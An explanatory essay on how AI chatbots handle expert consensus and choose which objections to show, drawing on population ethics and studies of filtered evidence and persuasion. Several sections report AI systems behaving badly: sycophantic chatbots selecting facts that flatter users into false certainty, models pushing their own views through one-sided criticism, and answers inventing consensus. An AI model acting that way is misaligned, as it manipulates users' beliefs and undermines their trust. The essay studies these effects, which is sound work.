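OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec asks its models to describe the significant views on a question, explain how much support each has and allocate attention accordingly, which amounts to a weight-of-evidence rule. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for balance and reticence mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as on the ethics of abortion. It adds that this does not license "false balance, or cowardice about uncomfortable truths". It says Claude should generally state the answer plainly where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the Earth.

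A US executive order of July 2025 sets rules for "unbiased" AI in the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be nonpartisan, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The order does not require equal space for both sides of a scientific question when the evidence strongly favors one. A supplier might still add the other side to protect itself if it expects officials to see a plain scientific conclusion as partisan.

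All these rules depend on someone first deciding whether a question is settled. Anthropic's examples are easy to classify, but most questions users ask fall somewhere between them.

### Questions without a consensus

Philosophy has an unusually good count of expert opinion. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries. One question was about the broad moral theories behind disputes like the one over the total view. *Consequentialism* judges acts by their outcomes, *deontology* by duties and rules, and *virtue ethics* by the character they express. Respondents could choose more than one theory, and 37% supported virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism.

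A chatbot could use these figures to steer a user without misquoting any of them. It could say that most philosophers do not favour consequentialism, which is true, since 69% did not choose it. But the same is true of deontology (68%) and virtue ethics (63%), and mentioning only one theory makes it look as if the profession has rejected it. The chatbot could also truthfully say that virtue ethics is the most popular theory, which suggests a clear lead when the actual one is very small. A fair answer would give the figures for all three theories.

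The survey also found near-consensus on some moral questions. About 82% of respondents considered abortion in the first trimester permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 13% considered it impermissible. That majority is close to the 86% of economists in Koehler's experiment who thought that higher taxi fares at busy times benefit consumers. Yet Anthropic treats abortion as a prime example of a topic on which an AI should be reticent.

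A chatbot could reasonably treat the two majorities differently. Economists can check a claim about taxi fares against prices and waiting times, but philosophers have no similar way to check a moral claim. Philosophers may also agree partly because they share a political outlook. But they have studied the arguments more closely than most people, and a user who asks what philosophers think should get the number. A chatbot can report the 82% as a fact about philosophers without offering it as the answer to the moral question.

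The majority view can depend on which experts are counted. In the 2009 round of the same survey, about 15% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards belief in God, but more than 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion did. The specialists know the arguments best, but they may also have entered the field because they already believed. A weight-of-evidence statement that mentions only one of these groups would mislead users, who couldn't tell from its wording that the other had been left out.

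### Declaring an open question settled

A mistaken claim of consensus can do as much harm as false balance. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact on social media that Covid-19 was not airborne. There was little direct evidence either way. In July, 239 scientists signed an appeal for health authorities to take airborne spread seriously, and the WHO later accepted in its guidance that people could catch the virus from the air. A chatbot that judged the weight of evidence by official announcements would have told users in spring 2020 that the question was settled. It would have been more accurate to say that few studies had looked for airborne spread and that health authorities doubted it.

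Inventing a consensus is a serious error because people who hear that experts agree tend to accept it, as experiments on consensus messages show. They would presumably do the same if a chatbot had invented the agreement. An invented consensus also discourages further questions, whereas with false balance the user at least learns that another view exists. Chatbots may be prone to this error because they so often sound sure. Tiller and colleagues found that answers were consistently confident, with few caveats, even though half were problematic.

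Developers can check whether an AI system is inventing a consensus by asking it, in several fresh conversations, what share of specialists holds a view, who counted them and when. If the figures vary or the source doesn't exist, the system should not write "most experts agree".

### Choosing between a verdict, weighted sides and equal sides

A rough calculation shows when each format misleads. Suppose a reader takes equal sides to mean that experts are split 50–50, and a verdict with no opposing view to mean that they are unanimous. If 93% of experts agree, the reader's estimate is off by 43 percentage points with equal sides and by 7 with a verdict. If 55% agree, it is off by 5 points with equal sides and by 45 with a verdict. The errors are equal at 75%. Weighted sides, which present both views and state how experts divide, avoid both errors if the count is right. Real readers won't interpret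 the formats this literally, but the calculation suggests using weighted sides across a wide middle range of expert agreement.

A builder could apply the following procedure:

1. Divide the answer into separate claims and classify each one on its own.
2. Give a verdict on anything that a proof, a calculation or overwhelming evidence settles. Mention a rejected view only if the user asks about it or is likely to meet it elsewhere, and then state how little support it has.
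3. For the remaining claims, look for a survey of specialists, a systematic review or an official assessment. Check who took part, what they were asked and how old the result is.
4. If the evidence or the experts clearly favour one side but a serious minority remains, present weighted sides and name the source of the weighting.
5. If specialists are closely divided, give the main positions equal treatment, even if there are more than two. Do the same when the disagreement is about values, and report any expert majority as a fact about the experts.
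6. If no good count exists, describe the evidence and tell the user that the balance of expert opinion is unknown.

The classification of a claim should not depend on whether the user sounds sceptical, although the explanation can respond to the user's doubts. When a claim falls between two categories, it is usually safest to show how strong each side is and state the uncertainty, because the user can then see the judgement and dispute it.

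In the population-ethics example, the chatbot should state as fact that the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and should report the evidence on overcrowding along with its uncertainty. It should describe specialists' main positions on whether the Repugnant Conclusion is a good reason to reject the total view, without picking a winner. It should not claim that "most philosophers" hold any of these positions unless it can cite a survey on the question.

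## How the choice of objection changes what a reader believes

A chatbot that correctly describes the balance of expert opinion still has to choose which objection to present, because most questions have more objections than fit in a short answer. That choice can greatly change what a reader believes, even if every sentence in each version is true.

Suppose a reader starts with even odds on the total view, or 50% belief. The chatbot argues in its favor that if one happy life is good, more happy lives must be better. The reader gives this argument a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 1 and belief to 75%. The chatbot then has three objections to choose from. One is the Repugnant Conclusion. Another is that the total view gives people a moral reason to have more children whenever the children would be happy and nobody else would lose out. The third is the difficulty of measuring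 wellbeing. The ratios below are invented, and this reader finds the Repugnant Conclusion more damaging than the reader in the earlier example did.

| Objection shown | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Belief in the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 75% |
| Measuring wellbeing | 1/1.1 | 2.73 | 73% |
| A reason to have more children | 1/2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Repugnant Conclusion | 1/6 | 0.5 | 33% |
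| All three | 1/13.2 | 0.23 | 19% |

Showing a reader the measurement objection instead of the Repugnant Conclusion changes their final confidence in the theory by 40 percentage points. The last row assumes that the objections are independent, but two of them probably aren't. The Repugnant Conclusion and the point about children both arise because the total view counts an extra happy life as an improvement, so a reader who has already lowered their confidence because of one should lower it less for the other. If the point about children added nothing new, a reader shown all three objections would end up with 31% confidence in the theory.

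The whole table also assumes that the reader takes each objection at face value and doesn't ask why the chatbot showed that one rather than another.

### Filtered evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, argues that taking selected facts at face value is a mistake. The essay describes a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and says, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The chance that the coin favours heads now depends on how the speaker chose what to report:

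- If the speaker picked those three flips before looking at them, each head doubles the odds. The odds become 8, and the chance is 89%.
- If the speaker always reports three heads when there are at least three, the statement reveals only that there were at least three. That happens 99.7% of the time with one coin and 70% with the other, so the chance is 59%.
- If the speaker lists every head, the other seven flips were tails. The odds become 1/16, and the chance is 6%.

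The listener hears the same true sentence each time. Yudkowsky's remedy is to treat the evidence as "a speaker with this way of choosing said this" rather than as the bare fact. For a chatbot, the evidence is that a system with a certain way of choosing objections printed this one. A reader who sees the measurement objection should become more confident in the total view if the system always prints the strongest objection, but would learn very little if the system avoids strong objections.

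Yudkowsky also warns against using this idea to dismiss any unwelcome argument. Someone who knows a debate well probably knows the best arguments on their own side, and has no reason to think that a hostile speaker is hiding more of them. The concern about filtering applies mainly to people who are new to a subject and have heard only one source. Many people who ask a chatbot about population ethics will be in that position.

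### Dziuda's model of a biased expert

Discounting filtered evidence gets harder when the speaker expects the listener to do it. Dziuda (2006), in *Strategic Argumentation*, worked out what happens then, using a game between an expert and a listener who must choose between two options. The rules are as follows:

1. A number of arguments exist, and each favours one of the two options. They all count equally, so the merit of an option is the share of all arguments that favour it.
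2. The expert knows every argument. The listener doesn't know what they are or how many there are.
3. The expert can show any selection of them. The listener can verify each argument shown, so the expert cannot invent or distort one. But the expert has no way to prove that nothing is missing.
4. The expert is either honest and shows everything, or biased and wants the listener to choose a particular option whatever its merit. The listener knows how common each type is, but not which one is speaking.

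If every biased expert hid all objections to the option they favoured, any one of them would do better by adding a single objection. A report with no objections would look suspicious, because honest experts rarely have nothing to say on the other side. A report with 50 supporting arguments and one objection could only come from an honest expert, so the listener would believe it completely and put the option's merit at 50/51, or 98%.

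As biased experts start doing this, the listener becomes suspicious of reports with one objection too, and some experts move on to two or three. They stop adding objections when another would hurt their case more than the added trust would help it. Below that cutoff, every number of objections must produce the same belief in the listener, because if some number worked better, biased experts would switch to it and the listener would learn to distrust it.

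A biased expert's reports contain objections, but the listener ignores them. A short list of objections could mean that few exist or that the expert is hiding many. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, these two inferences cancel out. The listener judges by the supporting arguments alone, since biased and honest experts both show all of those. The only exception is a report with more objections than the cutoff, which the listener believes in full because only honest experts send such reports.

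In an invented example, half of all experts are biased, the expert shows 50 supporting arguments, and the listener considers any number of objections from 0 to 50 equally likely. Dziuda's equation then gives a cutoff of about 18 objections. The table compares Dziuda's listener with one who accepts each objection shown and assumes there are no others.

| Objections shown beside 50 supporting arguments | Merit according to a listener who takes the report at face value | Merit according to Dziuda's listener |
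|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 74% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 18 | 74% | 74% |
| 30 | 63% | 63% |

A biased expert should show as few objections as possible to a listener who takes reports at face value. Dziuda's listener is harder to fool but can still be misled. If a biased expert has 40 objections and shows 10, the option's true merit is 56%, but the listener believes it is 74%. If an honest expert has only 10 objections and shows them all, the true merit is 83%, but the listener again believes it is 74%. The listener is right on average, but underrates an honest expert's strong case because some experts are biased.

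The published version, Dziuda (2011) in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, keeps both main results: biased experts send arguments for and against, and the arguments against do not influence the listener. It adds that a biased expert succeeds only by showing enough supporting arguments. A chatbot can usually produce enough arguments to meet this condition.

Applying this to AI answers takes some care. In Dziuda's model, all arguments are equally strong, so it can't represent a chatbot that shows a reasonable number of objections but picks weak ones. The listener in the model also knows a good deal, including how common bias is and roughly how many arguments to expect. In the 2006 paper, listeners do better the more familiar they are with the subject, because they have a clearer idea of what might be missing.

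Chatbot users may not know which side a system favours. Dziuda finds that a listener in that position should ignore short reports, because a few arguments on each side could come from an expert who is hiding objections or from one who is hiding support. By that reasoning, a suspicious reader should learn nothing from a chatbot's two-sentence summary of the case for and against the total view.

### How people handle selected evidence

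Real readers fall somewhere between Dziuda's listener and the one who takes everything at face value. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this with 414 students in New York. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each ball carried a letter from A to D, and 45% of the balls in the red urn were As, compared with 10% in the yellow one. One student, the sender, saw the urn's colour and balls drawn from it, and could show some of those balls to another student, the receiver. The sender earned more the more strongly the receiver believed the urn was red, while the receiver earned more for being accurate.

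When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, receivers put the chance that the urn was red at 82% on average, the correct figure given the urns' contents. When the sender had 50 balls and could show one, an A was much weaker evidence of red, because even a yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time. Receivers lowered their estimate, but only to 64%. Across all messages in that version, their guesses were about 10 percentage points too high, even allowing for a minority of senders who were reluctant to mislead.

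A rule requiring senders to show a ball would have made almost no difference here, because senders with 50 balls nearly always showed one. They misled receivers by choosing which ball to show. A company rule that every answer must include an objection has the same weakness, because it leaves open which objection to include.

Some people make no allowance for evidence they know has been held back. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess and held back most of the others. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start. In one task they saw 130, 130, 150 and 70, which average 120. The best estimate was about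 103, because the two missing numbers had to be below 100.

Many participants gave the simple average of the numbers on the screen. Of those who answered in a consistent way, 87% either corrected perfectly for the numbers they couldn't see or ignored them completely. A short reminder to think about the missing numbers cut this neglect by about half, so many people seem to have forgotten about them rather than failed at the arithmetic. More complicated numbers made the neglect worse.

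A line such as "other objections exist" might help readers of AI answers in the same way. But Enke's participants could roughly work out the missing numbers, while a newcomer to population ethics can't work out the Repugnant Conclusion from such a line and may be left with only a vague doubt.

Speakers seem to expect more scepticism than listeners apply. In the laboratory experiment *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes revealed more unfavourable information than senders who could disclose one, because they expected receivers to be suspicious of gaps. The receivers did not become more suspicious. If most readers behave like these receivers, each objection shown will affect them roughly as in the first table, and whoever picks the objection will have a good deal of influence over what readers believe.

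### Selection without intent

Dziuda's biased expert has a goal, but a chatbot can select objections in a biased way without one.

Models return to the same common arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by invited writers in 195 *New York Times* debates with essays that five leading models wrote on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models typically said that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. One human writer argued that hygiene standards differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings, and another argued that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

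Asking the models for a varied set of essays helped mostly with arguments that were already common. Together, the five models then recovered 98.1% of the arguments made by several human writers and 67.8% of those made by only one.

A rare argument isn't necessarily a good one, and Kim and colleagues did not measure quality. In population ethics, the models' tendency to choose common arguments might even help, because the most famous objection to the total view is also one of the most serious. The tendency does more harm where the strongest objection appears in a few specialist papers and a weaker one is widespread. The models in this study were also arguing their own case rather than looking for objections to it, so the effect on objections could be larger or smaller.

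Training may add to the problem. Developers often train chatbots with *reward models*, which score answers as a stand-in for human raters. Kim and colleagues gave two of these models pairs of essays from the same debate, one with a common main argument and the other with a unique one. The reward models scored the essay with the common argument higher in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of debates. Four other automated evaluators also tended to favor the common argument. The results suggest that training rewards chatbots for using common arguments, but the researchers did not train a chatbot on these scores to see whether it would use them more.

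Human raters introduce a different bias, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. A chatbot trained on their approval may learn to choose objections that its user won't mind. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested the effect of agreeable evidence by asking 557 people to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. A chatbot supplied a new sequence after each guess. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2".

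When the chatbot drew its examples from a random list of even-number sequences, 29.5% of people found the rule. When the researchers told it to give examples that obeyed the rule but also fitted the person's guess, such as 8-10-12, only 8.4% did. The share was similar, at 5.9%, when GPT-5.1 had no instructions about which examples to choose, and people became more confident in their wrong answers. More people dropped out of the group with random sequences, so the exact gap is uncertain.

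The remaining cause is lack of space, because a chatbot with room for one objection must leave out the others however well its developers have trained it. When senders in the urn experiment had 10 balls to choose from, letting them show three instead of one raised the correlation between receivers' guesses and the true colour from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, there was no reliable improvement, because senders could usually find three favourable balls as easily as one. A longer list of objections therefore helps most when it covers a good share of the serious ones, and three hand-picked objections from a large literature can mislead readers nearly as much as one.

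### What a reader can notice

Someone who is shown the total view with only the measurement objection has almost no way to tell that a stronger objection is missing. The one they see is true and relevant, and nothing in the answer suggests that a better one was left out. They can ask whether there are better objections, but the same system will choose which ones to offer next.

Over a long conversation, even a perfect reasoner can fail to notice that a chatbot is choosing which facts to share. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion and the chatbot has two facts available, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An agreeable chatbot passes on whichever fact better suits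 the opinion. It isn't trying to convince the user of anything in particular and, in this version, never says anything false. Yet the more often the chatbot selected facts this way, the more users ended up at least 99% sure of something untrue.

Other simulated users knew that the chatbot might be choosing facts to please them, and tried to estimate how often it did. They came to believe something false less often, but some still did. This happened more often with a chatbot that could only select true facts than with one that could also make facts up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts leaves less statistical evidence than inventing them.

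According to Farina and colleagues, exposing selection requires either direct evidence of how the sender chooses, such as an audit, or enough repeated observations to rule out chance. In the earlier finding by Pradhan and colleagues, models criticised a user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when they held the opposite view and 16% when they shared it. One such reply therefore reveals little about the model's view. Its likelihood ratio for the claim that the model disagrees with the user is 46/16, or about 2.9, which would raise a 50% guess to 74%, but only for a user who already knew both percentages.

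Someone who doesn't know a model's views has to collect enough replies to estimate them. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 46% and 16%, a tester would need about 35 replies to users on each side. One-sided praise for the side the user had rejected is an even clearer sign, appearing in 36% of replies when the model held that side and 4% when it did not. Testers should include moral questions, because every model in the study pushed its own views more than four times as hard on them as on public policy.

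A comparison of the objections a chatbot gives to users with different opinions has to use the same questions for both groups. If the chatbot offers weaker objections to one theory than to its rivals, there may be fewer good objections to that theory. But if its objections to the same theory get weaker when the user's stated opinion changes, the quality of the available objections cannot explain the difference.

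## How a weak, answered objection strengthens the original claim

After choosing an objection, a chatbot still has to decide how to state it and whether to answer it. In the earlier calculation, a reader who was 75% confident in the total view dropped to 73% on learning that wellbeing is hard to measure. Suppose the chatbot then adds that rival theories have to measure wellbeing too. The reply is correct, so the reader has good reason to go back to 75%. But the reader may also conclude that the total view has withstood criticism, even though the chatbot never mentioned the Repugnant Conclusion, which would have lowered the reader's confidence to 33%. The reader may then hold the total view more firmly than someone who saw no objection at all.

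### Straw men, weak men, hollow men and iron men

Unlike a straw man, a weak man does not rely on distortion. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, identified the weak man as a new form of the same fallacy. Ribeiro (2008) explains in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* that a speaker can misrepresent a whole debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to criticise.

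Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, describe a critic of locally grown food. Supporters of local food offer several separate reasons for it, including lower fuel use and help for local farm economies. The critic argues that the fuel savings are tiny and calls the whole idea ludicrous. The critic may be right about fuel, but that doesn't address the other reasons.

Aikin and Casey also describe the *hollow man*, in which the speaker makes up a silly view, attributes it to unnamed people and refutes it. Phrases such as "some say" are often a sign of this in human writing. They are a less useful sign in AI answers, because chatbots introduce real objections in the same way.

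The usual remedy is *steelmanning*, which means stating an opposing argument in its strongest form before judging it. Someone steelmanning the Repugnant Conclusion would anticipate the reply that human intuition can't cope with populations in the trillions. They could answer it with groups small enough for most people to picture, since the total view also prefers 20,000 people at level 1 to 100 people at level 100, because total welfare is 20,000 in the first group and 10,000 in the second.

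Steelmanning can go wrong too. Aikin and Casey use the term *iron man* for an argument that someone has made stronger than its owner's version. This can help, as when a teacher turns a student's rough remark into a better question, but it misleads when an audience takes the improved version for the original. In one of their examples, a US politician denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, and a blogger defended the politician by arguing that taxes fell overall during Reagan's presidency. The new claim was easier to defend, but it made the interviewer, who had the facts right, look mistaken.

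The table shows how each error could appear in the population-ethics answer.

| Error | What the chatbot writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | "Critics say the total view favours a world full of misery. But misery lowers the total." | Lives in the Repugnant Conclusion are barely worth living, which is better than miserable. |
| Weak man | "Critics say nobody can measure wellbeing. But rival theories have to measure it too." | Both sentences are true, but critics have much better objections. |
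| Hollow man | "Some say morality should never involve multiplication. But we multiply whenever we count lives saved." | The chatbot has made this critic up. |
| Iron man | "This essay raises the Repugnant Conclusion." | The user's essay only complained about crowding. |

When a user asks what can be said against the total view, a chatbot should make the objection as strong as it can. But if the user asks about a particular essay, the objection belongs to its author, so the chatbot should report what the essay argues and then say separately that a better argument exists.

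*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a 2026 study of how language processing researchers write, examines sentences that recommend one thing "rather than" another. It counts the rejected alternative as a straw man if no competent author in the field would seriously adopt or defend it. A builder could apply the same test to objections. The test would catch hollow men and crude straw men, but it would miss weak men, because competent philosophers do worry about measuring wellbeing.

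Replying to a poor argument can be useful. Many people believe that overcrowding refutes the total view, so a chatbot helps them by explaining why it doesn't. Aikin and Casey think such a reply becomes a mistake when the speaker uses it to end the discussion or to suggest that the other side isn't worth hearing. But if the chatbot's answer has room for only one objection, the discussion ends there even if the chatbot didn't intend it to. Readers will also tend to assume that the chatbot chose the objection most worth answering.

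### Whether readers notice a distorted opponent

Experiments suggest that people often notice straw men and dislike them. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, ran three experiments with 200 people each. Participants read exchanges in which two speakers disagreed about which of two charities deserved a donation. The first speaker gave two arguments for one charity. The second restated the first speaker's case accurately, restated it inaccurately, or did not restate it, and then argued for the other charity.

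People trusted the second speaker 0.39 points less on a seven-point scale when the restatement was inaccurate rather than accurate, and rated the reply 0.74 points less reasonable. The inaccuracy had no detectable effect on which charity they preferred. *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?* (Schumann, 2022) describes earlier experiments that also found that people agree less with speakers who misrepresent their opponents.

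Straw men may work better on careless readers. In a 2009 study by Bizer and colleagues, which Younis summarises, a straw man helped a fictitious political candidate when the election was in a distant state, but not when it was in the participant's own state. Participants presumably read more carefully when the result would affect them.

These findings offer little reassurance about chatbots, because Younis's participants could read the first speaker's own words and see that the restatement didn't match, while a chatbot user usually sees only the restatement. Even looking up the original wouldn't expose a weak man, since the chatbot has reported it accurately. Younis's second speaker also never refuted the first speaker's arguments, so the experiments don't show how much a distortion helps when a decisive-sounding reply follows it.

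### Answering an objection compared with only mentioning it

Persuasion researchers distinguish a *one-sided message*, which gives only supporting arguments, from a *two-sided message*, which also mentions opposing ones. A two-sided message is *refutational* if it answers the opposing arguments and *nonrefutational* if it does not.

*Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* (Allen, 1991) found that messages persuade most when they answer the other side, less when they ignore it, and least when they mention it without answering. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) had found the same order in an experiment with 17 messages. A larger meta-analysis by O'Keefe in 1999 confirmed it for topics outside advertising. In advertisements, neither kind of two-sided message was reliably more or less persuasive than a one-sided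 message, though few studies had tested advertisements that answer the other side. The audience's education and initial opinion seemed to matter little.

An objection that the chatbot answers can therefore make the original claim more persuasive, even though the builder included the objection to prevent one-sided persuasion. An unanswered objection is closer to what the builder wanted, because it makes the reader a little more hesitant to accept the claim.

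These average effects are very small, however. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the 107 comparisons in the 1999 review, which covered 20,111 people. They measured effects as correlations, where 0 means that one-sided and two-sided messages persuaded equally well. The average for all two-sided messages was −0.002. For those that left objections unanswered, it was negative but no lower than −0.049, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30, that would be a loss of at most 3 points. Since the overall average was so close to zero, messages that answered the objections must have produced a small gain.

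The results also vary widely between studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study should fall 95% of the time. For two-sided messages, it runs from −0.277 to 0.273. On the same 0–100 scale, adding the other side could lower or raise persuasion by about 17 points.

The effect of presenting both sides is hard to predict, as it is for most choices in message design. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 such choices, using 1,149 studies, and for 28 of them the prediction interval included both gains and losses in persuasion. Dividing the studies by audience or type of message barely made the effects easier to predict. A builder therefore can't assume that answering a particular objection will make readers more confident, or that leaving one unanswered will make them less confident.

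Part of the variation may come from the quality of the objections. The reviews sort messages by whether they answer the other side, so a message that refutes a trivial objection counts the same as one that barely answers a serious one. A chatbot that consistently chose easy objections might get a larger boost than the average, but these figures can't show whether it would. Argument quality does matter elsewhere in the same review, where messages with strong supporting arguments beat messages with weak ones by an average correlation of 0.19, or nearly 0.4 standard deviations, though that interval also included zero.

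### Protection against later arguments

An answered objection may also protect a belief from arguments that the reader hasn't met yet. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire compared this to a vaccine, which exposes the body to a weakened germ. He chose beliefs that participants had almost never heard anyone question, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments for the belief. Others read a few objections to it, each followed by a refutation. All of them later read a full-strength attack on the belief. Those who had read the refuted objections kept more of their original belief, a result McGuire called *inoculation*.

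McGuire argued that people who encounter a weak attack on their belief realize that others can challenge it, which motivates them to defend it, and that they learn how from the refutation. The objection must be too weak to persuade them. In a 2010 meta-analysis of later experiments, Banas and Rains found that inoculated people resisted persuasion better, on average, than people who received no message or only supporting arguments. The protection seemed to extend to objections that the message had not mentioned.

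Educators now use inoculation against misinformation, but the procedure doesn't require the belief it protects to be true. One belief McGuire used as an example was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend for the general population. The same procedure would have helped people resist the evidence against yearly X-rays.

A reader who has seen the total view survive the measurement objection might respond similarly to the Repugnant Conclusion. When they first encounter it, perhaps months later, they may dismiss it as one more complaint from critics who have already lost an argument. McGuire's results may apply particularly well to newcomers to population ethics because, like his subjects, they have seldom heard anyone attack the view they hold.

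There is some recent evidence from research on conspiracy theories that weak objections leave false beliefs harder to correct. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. Participants had rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the arguments they had previously heard against the belief were weak or unconvincing. Among those one standard deviation above the average rating, the AI lowered belief by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The estimated effect was about 3.5 points larger for each standard deviation lower the rating was, which implies a fall of roughly 16 points among those one standard deviation below the average.

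The study did not assign people to hear weak arguments, so the weak arguments may not have caused the difference. *Just the Facts* points out that some participants may be inclined to dismiss counterevidence, and that some of the beliefs may be closer to the truth, which would make the arguments against them really weaker. The AI still changed the minds of many people who had heard only poor arguments, so any protection was partial.

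### When surviving an objection makes people more certain

*Attitude certainty*, or how sure someone is of their view, can increase without the view itself changing. It matters because people act more consistently on views they are sure of and defend them better against later attacks.

In experiments published in 2002, Tormala and Petty asked people to argue against a message that contradicted their own opinion. They told some people that the message's reasons were strong and others that they were weak. Both groups ended with similar opinions, but those who thought they had resisted strong reasons became more certain, while the others' certainty didn't change. In a 2004 follow-up, resisting a message raised certainty when it came from an expert source but not when it came from an inexpert one. The source's expertise made this difference only when people were thinking carefully about the message.

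*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) shows that labelling opposing arguments as strong or weak can affect readers' certainty in their own view, even when the arguments are the same. In the first of its two experiments, 241 students who supported drug testing for welfare recipients read the same three arguments against it. Half expected the strongest reasons against drug testing, and half expected the weakest. They then wrote down their thoughts and received a fake computer analysis of what they had written. Some were told that they had refuted the message very well, and others that they had strongly supported their own opinion. The table gives their average certainty afterwards on a nine-point scale.

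| What the computer told students they had done | Message labelled "weakest" | Message labelled "strongest" |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted the message | 6.12 | 7.01 |
| Supported their own opinion | 6.66 | 6.53 |

Among students who believed they had refuted the message, the label changed certainty by 0.53 standard deviations. It did not reliably change the other students' certainty, or anyone's opinion of drug testing. In the second experiment, 287 students read about a proposal to make them work for their university. The label again affected certainty among those who thought they had refuted the message, but by less, about a third of a standard deviation. Students who thought they had refuted the strongest reasons were also more willing to argue for their opinion in public or sign a petition.

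Neither experiment included students who read no message, so the results can't show whether the difference came from a gain after beating "strong" reasons or a loss after beating "weak" ones. Tormala and Petty's results point to a gain. A loss is also plausible, since someone who struggles to beat the other side's worst arguments might start to wonder about the better ones.

These experiments suggest that a chatbot should be more concerned about presenting a weak objection as strong than about presenting one that is plainly weak. If it writes "A minor complaint is that wellbeing is hard to measure" and then answers the complaint, the reader's certainty should rise little. If it instead writes "The strongest objection is that wellbeing is hard to measure", the same easy reply would seem to defeat a serious challenge, especially to users who regard the chatbot as an expert.

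Applying these experiments to AI answers is a large extrapolation, because participants came up with their own counterarguments, whereas a chatbot usually supplies the reply. Readers may gain less confidence from a rebuttal they didn't produce themselves. The closest match is a longer conversation in which the chatbot presents what it calls "the best case against" the user's view and the user refutes it. Becoming more certain is reasonable if that objection really is the strongest, so the label does more harm when it is false, even if users react the same way in both cases.

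### Assigned critics

A separate AI critic might solve some of these problems, but research on a similar practice raises doubts. Organisations have long appointed a *devil's advocate*, a person whose job is to argue against whatever the group favours. Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who faced a sincere dissenter produced more original thinking than people who faced someone playing the role. The role-player tended to prompt people to think of further reasons for what they already believed.

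One possible reason is that role-players argue badly. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, note that people struggle to argue for something they don't believe, and that their counterarguments can be superficial. Listeners may also discount a critic they know is only arguing an assigned position.

An AI critic that objects to every answer is much like an appointed devil's advocate. It might argue better, since Pradhan and colleagues found that models could argue well for either side on request. But *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models debate more persuasively when defending what they believe. The results may differ because writing a one-sided case is easier than winning an exchange with an opponent. A builder who uses one model for both the answer and the criticism should test whether the criticism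 is weaker.

Direct studies of AI devil's advocates have mixed results, and few of them measure whether people end up with more accurate beliefs. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, formed 24 groups of four people, each with three senior members and one junior member who disagreed with them. When an AI posted a counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages, the groups had a more flexible atmosphere and were more satisfied. In another version, where the AI also passed on the junior members' private objections in its own words, the junior members took part more but felt less safe speaking up.

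Satisfaction is a poor test of a safeguard meant to provide balance. Lee and colleagues designed the AI to ask questions and avoid confrontation, which may suit a tense meeting, but a group could also enjoy an objection because it is easy to dismiss.

Han and Martelaro made their AI critic harsher because professional designers had told them that constructive conflict needs "bite". They asked 45 design students to redesign a website for reporting problems such as potholes to a local government. After a first draft, some students reviewed their work without help, some followed written steps for imagining how different groups might object, and some received objections from the AI. Students with either kind of help reported reconsidering more and made more improvements than those with none. Students who used the AI also produced and discarded more ideas.

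With only about 15 students in each group, the study is too small to show how the AI compares with the written steps. It does suggest that a safeguard can prompt people to find objections themselves. But a newcomer to population ethics may stop at objections about measurement or crowding, and so produce a weak man without the chatbot's help.

Other research shows that opposing arguments from an AI can have a real effect on people's beliefs. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered questions with the help of an older OpenAI model that gave its own guess. Some participants also saw AI-written arguments for both possible answers. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds people gave the model's guess by about 5 without those arguments and about 2.9 with them. Someone who began at 50% would end at 83% without the arguments and 74% with them.

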